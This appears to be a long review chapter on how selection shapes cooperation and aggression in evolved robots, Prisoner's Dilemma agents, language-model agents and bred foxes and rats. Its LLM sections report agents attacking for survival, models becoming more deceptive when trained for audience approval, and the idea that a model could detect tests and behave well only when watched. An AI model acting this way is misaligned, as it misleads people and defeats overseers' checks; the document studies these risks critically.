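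In Avida, by contrast, mate choice reinforced natural selection. One likely reason is that Avida's females could only prefer larger displays, whereas the preferences described above could change in any direction. Avida's display was also separate from the abilities that natural selection favoured, so it could grow without damaging them. In the experiment described above, natural selection and mate choice acted on the same two traits and could pull them in opposite directions.

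Neither trait represented behaviour towards others. But if one had been a tendency to share food, the same process could have made the population generous for hundreds of generations and then selfish again. Agents that evolve to prefer kind mates may later lose that preference.

### Partner choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In some early simulations that measured cooperation directly, agents chose partners for a game, not for mating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners* (Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion, 1994) found that mutual cooperation emerged faster when players could choose and refuse partners than when everyone had to play everyone else.

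Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, explored the same idea with populations of 30 players and 150 rounds per generation. Each player estimates how many points it will get from a game with each of the others. The estimates start at 3, and after every game the player updates the one for its partner:

new estimate = 0.7 × old estimate + 0.3 × latest payoff

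In each round, a player makes an offer to the partner for whom it has the highest estimate and refuses offers from any player whose estimate is below 1.6. If a partner defects against a cooperator, the cooperator gets 0 and its estimate of that partner falls from 3 to 2.1, so it will still play with that partner. After a second defection, the estimate falls to 1.47 and the cooperator refuses any more games with that partner. A player whose offer is refused gets 1 point, and a player that neither makes nor accepts an offer gets 1.6.

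Ashlock and colleagues ran 40 populations with these rules and 40 with random partners, for 500 generations each. With random partners, many populations never became fully cooperative, and average payoffs varied widely between populations. With partner choice, nearly all populations either cooperated fully or consisted of players that defected once against each partner and cooperated from then on. Populations of the second kind averaged about 2.69 points, close to the 3 points for full cooperation.

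Cooperators were not always safe, however. Ashlock and colleagues describe populations of "Bobs", who defected once against each new partner. Occasionally a mutation produced a "Raquel", who always cooperated with them. Each Bob earned 5 points by defecting against her once, and then preferred her as a partner to the other Bobs. Raquel played so many cooperative games that she did best and had offspring like herself. But more Raquels gave each Bob more chances to earn 5 points, so the Bobs eventually overtook them, and the Raquels usually died out.

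Players could also be too choosy. When Ashlock and colleagues lowered the weight on the old estimate from 0.7 to 0.4, a cooperator that was exploited once refused all further games. Some populations then became "wallflowers", whose members defected against one another until they all stopped playing. The same happened when a refused offer earned 2.75 points instead of 1, because being refused was better than mutual defection.

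The starting population also mattered. On average, only about 1.5 of the 30 random strategies would always cooperate with a copy of themselves, and a lone cooperator has no one to cooperate with. When Ashlock and colleagues doubled the population to 60 and allowed more rounds, the wallflowers disappeared at both settings they tested.

In 196 runs of 2,000 generations, the threshold for refusing partners also evolved. It reached about 2.1 on average, roughly the level at which one exploitation ends the relationship. The average payoff was about 2.8, lower than with the threshold fixed at 1.6, partly because agents in some populations stopped playing with one another. Selection on individual agents had made them less tolerant than was good for the population. Evolved choosiness did less harm in Roberts's simulation of agents choosing whom to help, but those agents could see one another's records,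 so they didn't have to learn by being exploited.

After each generation, the program kept the 20 players with the highest average payoffs and bred ten new ones from them. A popular game partner was not a preferred parent unless its games also went well. The simulations are therefore good evidence that partner choice can favour cooperation, but only indirect evidence about mate choice. (One of the original aims was in fact to model how people choose sexual partners, to help control the spread of AIDS.)

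### Help and harm in the measurements

These experiments differ so much in what they measured that their results can't be combined into one verdict on mate choice.

| Experiment | Could agents prefer some partners? | Main measurements | Help or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elfwing and Doya | No | Time spent feeding and waiting, matings, offspring | Waiting helped partners; no measure of aggression |
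| Peterson and colleagues | No | Walking, population size | Neither |
| Rahman | Yes, by body size | Size, choice of actions, offspring | Pushing, but not counted separately from following |
| Chandler and colleagues | Yes, by display | Displays, preferences, viability | Neither |
| Miller and Todd | Yes, by two abstract traits | Traits, preferences | Neither |
| Ashlock and colleagues | Yes, but only for games | Payoffs, patterns of play | Cooperation and defection |

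Agents in these experiments never chose mates by how those mates had treated others. The females in Rahman's experiment came closest, since the large males they approached could also push hardest. But large males were also more fertile, so the females' preference may have had nothing to do with pushing. We can't tell from this whether mate choice would favour aggression if strength and fertility weren't linked.

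None of the experiments included people or recorded behaviour towards them. Even among the robots, helpful behaviour could be very selective. Trackers followed a Cyber Rodent's tail-lamp, which a person would not have, and they did not wait for a robot whose lamp was off. The lamp went off after mating and stayed off until the robot had eaten or some time had passed.

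## Tests with language-model agents under survival, mating and audience pressure

The robots and digital organisms in the mating experiments started with almost no behaviour of their own and had to evolve or learn it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about courtship, trade and war. An experimenter can describe a world in a prompt and may see agents fight or share within a few turns. Experiments are therefore quick, but it is easy to mistake behaviour the model learned in training for the result of selection.

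### Survival and mating in one arena

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, compared survival pressure with mate choice and counted attacks under both. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled all sixteen agents on a small grid with eight sources of food and five of tokens, a kind of money. On each turn an agent could gather, move, rest, train, trade, or spend a token to attack another agent in the same cell. Each turn it also lost a fixed amount of food, called upkeep, and it died if it ran out. The table shows the six main survival runs, which differed only in upkeep.

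| Upkeep per turn | Completed trades | Attacks | Attacks as a share of actions | Agents alive at the end | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 76 | 11.7% | 3 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | 85 | 11.5% | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 11.7% | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 14.6% | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 12.7% | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 9.5% | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk compares the peak of 29 trades to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, according to which performance is best under moderate stress. But the peak comes from a single run. Three earlier runs with a low upkeep of 2 and the same number of food and token sources had 0, 4 and 37 trades, so one of them exceeded the peak, though they used an older version of the software and aren't exact repeats. Attacks also made up the largest share of actions at an upkeep of 5, so medium scarcity didn't make the agents more peaceful, even if it made them more cooperative.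 The number of attacks fell at higher upkeep mainly because agents died sooner and took fewer actions.

For the mating run, Pasichnyk made eight agents "providers" and eight "choosers". A provider could propose to a chooser in the same cell, which used 6 food and 3 tokens. The chooser saw the provider's attributes and resources before accepting or refusing. Responding used 12 food and 5 tokens, apparently even if the chooser refused. The unequal amounts follow the biologist Robert Trivers's argument that the sex that invests more in offspring should be choosier. Upkeep was 2, as in the two easiest survival runs. Over 40 turns, the agents made 17 attempts to reproduce, had 3 offspring, sent 8 messages, completed 6 trades and made no attacks.

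### Whether mate choice removed the aggression

Pasichnyk concludes that sexual selection "eliminates inter-agent aggression entirely". The contrast with 76 and 85 attacks is large, and all 21 survival runs, including the earlier ones, had at least one attack. But there was only one mating run. Even if 95% of mating runs contained attacks, a single run would have a 5% chance of containing none, so by the usual 5% standard the result is compatible with attacks in as many as 95% of mating runs.

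The mating run also used a smaller grid than the survival runs, 7 by 7 cells instead of 9 by 9, and lasted 40 turns instead of 60. These differences probably don't explain the result, since a smaller grid should bring agents together more often, and 76 attacks in 60 turns is equivalent to about 50 in 40.

The new actions are a more plausible explanation. Mating and sending messages both used tokens, so an agent saving up to mate had a reason not to spend them on attacks, regardless of its attitude to potential mates. The prompt's wording may also have mattered. In the survival runs, it began by calling the world a survival arena, which is hardly neutral, although Pasichnyk describes the prompt as free of behavioural hints.

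In the mating run, 7 of the 19 agents died, although Pasichnyk presents sexual selection as a softer pressure under which all agents survive. A chooser used as much food to consider one proposal as it did for six turns of upkeep, so some agents may have starved because of mating.

The more basic problem is that aggression could not evolve in this run. Offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' strength, speed and other attributes, but the same unchanging model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made every agent's decisions, so an aggressive agent could not pass on its aggression. The run shows how a fixed model responds to a description of a situation in which it can reproduce, not what many generations of mate choice would favour. A fairer test of how the situation affects behaviour would keep the grid, prices and actions the same, change only whether choosers can refuse, and repeat both versions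 many times.

### Two agents with no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models into a world based on the 1990s simulation Sugarscape. Agents used energy whether they moved or stayed still, and died when they ran out. They could share energy, or kill another agent and take what it had. The prompt listed these options without giving the agents a goal.

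In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were newer than GPT-4o. One of the five, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3% of trials. Only GPT-4o had an attack rate above 80%, although Masumori and Ikegami write in their summary that the strongest models did.

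When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. These figures fit six trials per model, which would mean a fall from five in six to one in six. With so few trials, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

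Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change may show that its attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, which the game framing switched off. The model could equally have been continuing a different kind of story under each framing. In either case, the winner of an attack would soon have died too, because there was no food.

In another test, they instructed a single agent to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison, and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in every trial. This test is more relevant to how agents treat people, since a person wrote the instruction. But refusing harmed nobody, and an agent might reasonably take a warning of death as a reason to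 stay away.

Agents in this world could also reproduce, and in one experiment with plenty of food, GPT-4o-mini agents did so without being instructed to. Their offspring were copies of the same model with the same rules, so again no difference in behaviour could be inherited.

### Stories in which kindness is dangerous

*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) tested neural networks improved by artificial evolution, a network trained by a standard statistical method, and GPT-4o as players in short adventure scenes. GPT-4o also wrote the scenes, each with four options, decided which options would kill the player, and gave each option an ethics score. As the scenes became more dangerous, the players' choices scored lower on ethics. Waldner and Miikkulainen conclude that selecting for survival inherently increases the risk of unethical behaviour.

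However, they had built much of this conflict into the stories. They told GPT-4o that ethical decisions are generally harder to reconcile with survival at higher danger. In the resulting scenes, at a danger level of 2 out of 10, the options that led to survival had an average ethics score of 0.78, and the fatal ones 0.65. At level 8, the averages were 0.63 and 0.79. A player that was simply good at picking the options that led to survival would therefore look kind in the less dangerous scenes and unkind in the more dangerous ones. The scoring guide also gave selfishness a zero, the same as cruelty, so an option that saved the player and harmed nobody could still get the lowest mark.

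Only the evolved networks had gone through selection, and their results don't support the conclusion. Fitness measured how accurately a network predicted which options were survivable. In each of three rounds of 25 generations, the correlation between fitness and ethics score was about 0.03 or less in absolute value, so selection favoured neither good nor bad conduct. The drop in ethics scores as danger increased was statistically significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.001), which did not go through selection in this experiment, but not for the evolved player (p = 0.23).

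### Advice passed down the generations

Language-model agents can inherit behaviour if they pass on instructions in words. Vallinder and Hughes tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) with groups of twelve agents that took turns giving each other resources. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up, so all the agents could become rich by being generous, but each did better by keeping its own resources. Donors could see how much the recipient had recently given to someone else. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents stayed, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

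Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose in three runs and failed to develop in two. The successful runs began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the others with 44% and 47%, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome. With GPT-4o, resources declined in all five runs. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash were mixed, with several increases followed by a crash.

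Donors could also punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to take resources away from the recipient. This option supported cooperation among Claude agents, which punished in only 0.06% of encounters and became richer than they did without it. Gemini agents punished in about 14% of encounters and became poorer.

We can't tell how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. Each new agent rewrote the advice it received. If Claude tends to make strategies slightly more generous when it rewrites them, donations would rise even if the survivors were picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility. In their best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from.

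### Selection on instructions, with a control

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the missing comparison. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, each with its own written instructions, earned 100 units for each arithmetic question they answered. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged them one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. In a third version, agents were removed and copied at random. The agents never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right.

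| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Average tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs. The rise without selection wasn't statistically significant but was large enough to show why Vallinder and Hughes needed such a control. Rewriting alone may explain a good part of the improvement in the first market, but it can't explain the collapse in the second, where accuracy moved the other way. In eight of the second market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Their instructions included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

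The market favoured short answers, which also led to more wrong ones, because Claude makes more mistakes in arithmetic when it writes out less of its working. Biologists call such features correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. Selection among agents could therefore affect people who take no part in it. If a model's habits towards other agents are linked to its habits towards users, changing the first would change the second. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't measure either kind of social behaviour, so we don't yet know whether such a link exists.

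### Newer models in games of cooperation

Two other studies from 2026 tested newer models under selection in different games, so neither directly replicates Vallinder and Hughes. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Populations of twelve agents, four with each attitude, then evolved until one attitude had taken over. More successful attitudes were more likely to spread. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process 500 times for each of twelve combinations of model and prompt.

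The aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the combination, compared with the 33% expected if success made no difference. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake, it took over more often in all twelve combinations, and in up to 40% of runs. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies also made aggression more successful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the aggressive share from 2% to 23%, because the revised aggressive strategies earned almost as much as the cooperative ones.

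GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, while GPT-4o was the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's study. The choice of game is a more likely explanation for this difference than the newer generation of models, which Zúñiga Bolívar suggests may be the reason, because cooperation took over in 53% of GPT-4o's runs and aggression in 14% in an earlier round of the same Prisoner's Dilemma test.

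In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants followed selfish or public-spirited strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Users tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by others who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up with little.

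One of the games shows why. As in the rice game in Senegal, contributions to a common fund double and everyone gets an equal share. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others contributed, not who, so they can't avoid or punish a particular free-rider, unlike agents in the simulations where partner choice supported cooperation.

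In both studies the researchers assigned the attitudes, and selection only changed how common each one was. No new form of helping or attacking could arise, so the results show only which of the models' existing strategies spread.

### Training to win over an audience

People, or programs simulating them, can also shape a model by rewarding the messages they prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages at a time, and training made the models more likely to produce messages like the winners. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The experiment had no population of agents, but the audience's choices changed the models' later behaviour, which could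 not happen in the survival arena.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows results for models that also learned from comments. The measure is misrepresentation for the sales task and disinformation for the other two.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
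| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had been told to stay truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% on social media. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%. In sales, Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from 23 to about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024.

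Some of the headline comparisons also combine mismatched results. In their summary, El and Zou pair a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen. Both sales figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. The "6.3% increase in sales" is actually a win rate 6.3 percentage points above an even split.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by life stories. Misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18% on average, and so did populist language in election messages. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can clearly make a model more deceptive, but how much depends on the model, the task and the audience.

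Larger models show a similar pattern when they revise their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, competed for contracts from a client played by GPT-4o. After a round of bidding, each model reflected on the result and rewrote its strategy. When deception was allowed, Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12% to 56% and made more false claims.

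Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they didn't test whether a few honest bidders could spread among deceptive ones, and the agents revised their instructions only once. The models were also deceptive before any revision, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids without permission to deceive.

The customers in all these contests were programs, which may be easier to fool than people, or fooled by different things. El and Zou therefore showed people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one written after. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to people. Only a few percent of the pitches contained misrepresentations, so most of that advantage probably came from something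 other than deception.

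## Breeding experiments in which humans decide who reproduces

Unlike the robots and digital organisms, foxes and rats at a Siberian institute were selected for dozens of generations based on how they treated people. People there approached each animal, recorded its reaction, and chose the parents accordingly. This simple form of breeder selection produced both animals that seek people out and animals that attack them.

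### The tame foxes of Novosibirsk

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk in 1959 to find out whether selection for tameness alone could explain the features that dogs and other domestic animals share. He started with 30 males and 100 females. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), most came from a fur farm in Estonia and were already tamer than wild foxes.

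Lyudmila Trut did much of the testing. In the early years she put on gloves two inches thick, opened each cage and placed a stick inside. Trut recalls in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that most foxes attacked or cowered at the back, but a few watched calmly, and these became the parents of the next generation.

Later tests began when a pup was a month old. An experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could go to other pups instead. The experimenter repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and then assigned it to a class. Foxes in Class III fled or bit when handled. Those in Class II put up with handling, and those in Class I wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation Trut had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered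 for attention and licked people as dogs do.

Typically, no more than 4 or 5% of the male foxes and about 20% of the females bred. Nobody trained them, and most had only brief contact with people. The table combines figures from Trut's two articles.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th (1999) | 70–80% |
| 58th (2017) | About 70% |

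The share of foxes above the fixed threshold for tameness has not risen since 1999. Trut says the tame foxes have become even friendlier, which this share doesn't measure. By 1999 even the Class III foxes were tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes, so tameness had increased across the whole population, not just among its best members.

A standard formula from animal breeding shows how this could happen so quickly:

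R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and R is the change in the average per generation. Trut and her colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions. If tameness follows a bell curve, parents chosen at Trut's rates average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the next generation should gain about 0.35 × 1.7 = 0.6 standard deviations. Ten generations at that rate would make the average fox tamer than almost any fox in the founding population. In practice, progress slows as selection uses up the variation, but reaching that point requires no new mutations.

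### Foxes and rats bred for aggression

The institute also bred foxes for aggression towards people, and Trut used both lines to test whether the difference in behaviour was inherited. She operated on pairs of females about a week into pregnancy, one tame and one aggressive. In each pair, she replaced some of one female's embryos with embryos from the other. The recipient was the tame female in some pairs and the aggressive female in others. She gave birth to a mixed litter, and the pups' coat colours showed which were her own.

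The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. In one litter, tame pups that could barely walk rushed to the cage door wagging their tails when a person came near. Their aggressive foster mother growled, grabbed them by the neck and threw them back into the nest. Her own pups growled at the person. The observers could have identified each pup's origin from its coat colour, which might have biased their records. But growling is hard to confuse with tail-wagging, and Simpson (2020), in *Fear and Foxes*, reports that swapping newborn pups between mothers gave the same result.

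The institute has bred rats for tameness and for aggression since 1972. The breeders scored each rat's reaction to an approaching hand, according to *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors* (Singh, Albert and colleagues, 2017). In each generation, the tamest 30% and the most aggressive 30% became parents (The Molecular Ecologist, *From cats to rats*, 2014). Behaviour had changed significantly within 13 generations. After more than sixty, people could handle and even pet the tame rats, while the aggressive ones immediately tried to escape or attack, according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes.

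In one of the two lines of rats, selection favoured attacks on people only because people bred from the attackers. Both lines depended completely on humans for food and shelter, as Butler imagined machines would. That dependence did not make the aggressive rats gentler, because the breeders fed them regardless of their behaviour.

The fox and rat programmes each bred only one line in each direction, so chance could have caused some of the differences between lines. A mouse experiment was better designed, with two selected groups and two unselected ones. After 27 generations of breeding for contact with a human hand, both selected groups touched the hand for longer than the unselected mice, according to *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut*.

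### Behaviour the tests did not cover

To produce tame animals, the breeders selected those that did well in a short test. In rats, this also changed behaviour outside the test. *Defensive reactions of “wild‐type” and “Domesticated” wild rats to approach and contact* compared rats of the 35th generation in a range of situations. The tame rats fled more slowly from an approaching person and startled less at a handclap. They also squealed and boxed less when something touched their whiskers or when they met an anaesthetised rat. Selection on reactions to people had therefore changed reactions to another rat, though only to one that could not fight back.

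The fox experiment is a reason not to assume that this always happens. When Trut and her colleagues tested tame pups in groups, the pups' friendliness towards people led them to compete for the handler's attention, and they snarled fiercely at one another.

Even towards people, tameness had exceptions. In 1974 Trut moved into a small house with Pushinka, a pregnant elite fox, who soon began lying at her feet. One evening in July, Pushinka heard footsteps, ran at the night guard and barked like a guard dog. She had never been aggressive towards a person before. Trut interpreted this as doglike loyalty, and it may well have been. But it also showed that a fox bred from generations selected for friendliness could still be aggressive towards a person in a situation unlike any in the tests.

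The choice of test also affects what kind of tameness evolves. *Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock* divides tameness into a motivation to approach people and a reluctance to avoid them. A rat with no interest in people passes a test of reluctance to avoid them if it ignores an approaching hand. The elite foxes had to meet a stricter standard by seeking contact.

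### The dispute over the domestication syndrome

Belyaev thought that the genes behind tameness also regulate hormones and early development. He therefore expected selection for tameness to produce the floppy ears, curled tails and white patches seen in many domestic animals, a set of traits biologists call the domestication syndrome.

The foxes seemed to confirm it. Trut reported that white patches appeared from about the eighth to tenth generation, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, and then shorter legs and tails after 15 to 20 generations. Most of these traits were rare, appearing in a few foxes per ten thousand to a few per hundred. Trut argued that inbreeding could not explain them, because the breeders had avoided mating close relatives and some of the traits came from dominant genes, which can't stay hidden in a population.

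*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred them since the 1880s. A promoter of the fur trade sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Photographs and farm records show that some Canadian foxes were friendly, white-spotted or floppy-eared decades before Belyaev started. Belyaev never hid that his foxes came from farms, but he called the unselected ones "wild controls", and many later writers thought he had started with wild animals.

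Lord and colleagues proposed three conditions for calling a trait a side effect of tameness. It must appear or spread when selection for tameness starts, it must be more common in selected animals than in unselected ones, and within the selected population, tamer individuals must be more likely to have it. White patches occurred in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears stayed floppy beyond three weeks in 0.23% of selected foxes and 0.17% of unselected ones. Differences as large as those for patches and tails could still arise by chance in small, separate populations. Lord and colleagues found no published data on whether tamer foxes were more likely to have the traits, so the third condition remains untested in the foxes.

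Several replies followed in 2020, including a critical letter from Zeder, *Straw Foxes*. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) accepts the criticism of the fox experiment but argues that the three conditions are too strict and that domestic animals share a few core traits. It also concedes that there is little evidence that one set of genes causes them all. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answered that only tameness is common to all domestic animals, and that this is true by definition. They also criticised the comparisons behind the other traits. For example, researchers had compared the brains of domestic horses with those of Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from domestic horses.

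The rats provide a more direct test, because researchers crossed the two lines and looked at which traits their descendants inherited together. *The taming of the neural crest* reports that genes for white patches and genes for tameness were inherited separately, which could not have happened if the same genes had caused both. Singh and colleagues did find shorter, wider snouts in 33 tame rats than in 22 aggressive ones, much as in the foxes. But the males' skulls had not become more like the females', a change Trut had reported in foxes, and because there was only one line of each kind, the difference in snouts could be due to chance.

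Tameness also doesn't seem to have the same biological basis in foxes and rats. Trut found more of the brain chemical serotonin in tame foxes than in unselected ones, while *Phenotypic differences in behavior, physiology and neurochemistry between rats selected for tameness* (2008) reports less serotonin in tame rats than in aggressive ones. The comparison groups differ, so these findings may not contradict each other. According to Simpson, the strongest candidate genes in the rats don't overlap with those in the foxes.

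Belyaev's theory of side effects is therefore unproven, and the rat crosses are evidence against it, at least for white patches. The foxes' behaviour did change, as Lord and colleagues accept, but they point out that friendly foxes existed from the start, so selection only had to make them more common and combine their genes. Belyaev's attempt with wild river otters was less successful. Only eight of 50 captured otters contributed to the next generation, and the institute gave up.

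### Players who hunted artificial prey

People can also decide which variants reproduce without preferring any of them. In *Shining a light on camouflage evolution*, Hancock, Cuthill and Troscianko (2026) had people act as predators in an online game based on their CamoEvo software. Players searched photographs of British woods, heaths, meadows and shores for a small patterned disc and clicked on it as fast as they could. Genes controlled the disc's colours, markings, shading and gloss.

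The experiment had 84 populations, one for each combination of 28 habitats and three kinds of lighting (direct, diffuse or mixed). Each population had 24 discs, and a single player hunted all of them in each generation. The half that the player noticed first died, except that the four best discs from the previous generation were spared. The survivors then paired at random, and their offspring replaced the discs that had died. Running every population through 20 generations took 1,764 plays.

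The median time a disc survived rose 58%, from 649 to 1,026 milliseconds. Most discs still lasted only about a second, and players ran out of time on just 312 of 42,336 occasions. Discs became harder to find in 65 of the 84 populations and easier to find in 12. Most of the 19 populations in which discs did not become harder to find were in habitats with plain backgrounds, where a pattern has less to blend into.

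The discs' colours started out random and moved towards the average colour of their surroundings. A close colour match was the best single predictor of survival, though markings that broke up the disc's outline also helped discs survive. Under direct light, discs evolved stronger countershading, a gradient from dark on the lit side to pale on the shaded side that makes a round object look flat. In habitats with tall vegetation, they also evolved vertical markings like the shadows of stems, perhaps partly because Hancock and colleagues had lined the discs up with the light in those scenes.

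Countershading brought no benefit on gravel. Many discs, there and elsewhere, came to look like a single stone, so a player could look straight at one and mistake it for something else. Neither the players nor the researchers had asked for this resemblance. The players tried to catch every disc, and the discs that best exploited weaknesses in human vision bred.

The foxes and the discs both evolved in response to people. In the fox experiment, people bred from the animals they liked, while in the game they removed the discs they noticed. Breeding for good behaviour produces more of whatever looks like good behaviour to the breeder, and only removing bad cases also produces more of the ones that are hard to spot.

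### From animals to artificial agents

The formula for the response to selection should also apply to artificial agents. If agents differ heritably in how they react to people, and people test that reaction to decide which agents to copy, the average reaction should shift in whichever direction the testers choose. It could shift much faster than in foxes, which breed once a year. But the agents have to differ to begin with, so selection couldn't change how robots react to people if none of their sensors register people.

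In rats, tameness spread beyond the test used for selection, but this effect is less likely to carry over to robots. Mammals have a general system for fear and stress, and selection on one frightening situation can make the whole system less reactive. In Trut's tame foxes, stress hormones fell to slightly more than half the normal level after 12 generations. Pups also began to show fear at nine weeks or later instead of six, which gave them longer to get used to people. A robot's controller has no such system unless someone builds one or it happens to evolve. Selection might change how a robot reacts to an approaching hand without changing how it reacts to a person lying on the floor.

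The foxes also couldn't work out what the test was for. To fake tameness, a pup would have had to act friendly in monthly tests from the age of one month, for a chance to breed that it knew nothing about. A language model can read a description of its own test, and it may be able to tell when it is being tested. One that behaves well only when tested could then spread, like the fakers in Lo and Zhao's model.

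The discs had no brains and still evolved to escape notice, so a system doesn't have to understand a test to evolve a way past it. People who delete every AI system they catch misbehaving would be selecting both for good conduct and for misconduct that is hard to detect. The number of detected cases would fall either way, so they couldn't use it to tell which of the two they were getting.

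## Repeated runs: how far the outcome can be predicted

Evolution in a computer is much easier to repeat than a breeding programme that takes decades. Researchers can start several populations under the same rules but with different random genes, let each evolve separately and compare the results. Each independent run is called a replicate.

Replicates can all change in the same direction, for instance towards more sharing, but end at different levels, or reach the same level by different mechanisms. Even replicates that behave alike in the environment they evolved in may behave differently in a situation none of them has met. Most evolved robots and digital organisms, for example, have never encountered a person.

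### Chance where selection is weak

In their test of Hamilton's rule with foraging robots, Waibel and colleagues used a standardised variance to measure how much the 20 replicates at each setting differed:

F = Var(p)/pq

Here p is the average proportion of food items that robots shared with their group, q is 1 − p, and Var(p) is the variance between populations. F is 0 if all populations share equally often, and 1 if every population shares either everything or nothing. Dividing the variance by pq makes the settings comparable, since populations can't differ much when the average is close to 0 or 1.

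F was 0.018 when relatedness (r) was greater than the cost-benefit ratio (c/b), 0.015 when it was smaller, and 0.204 when the two were equal. When they were equal, robots shared about half of their items on average, so an F of 0.204 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points between populations. If robots shared 95% of their items on average, an F of 0.018 would correspond to a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

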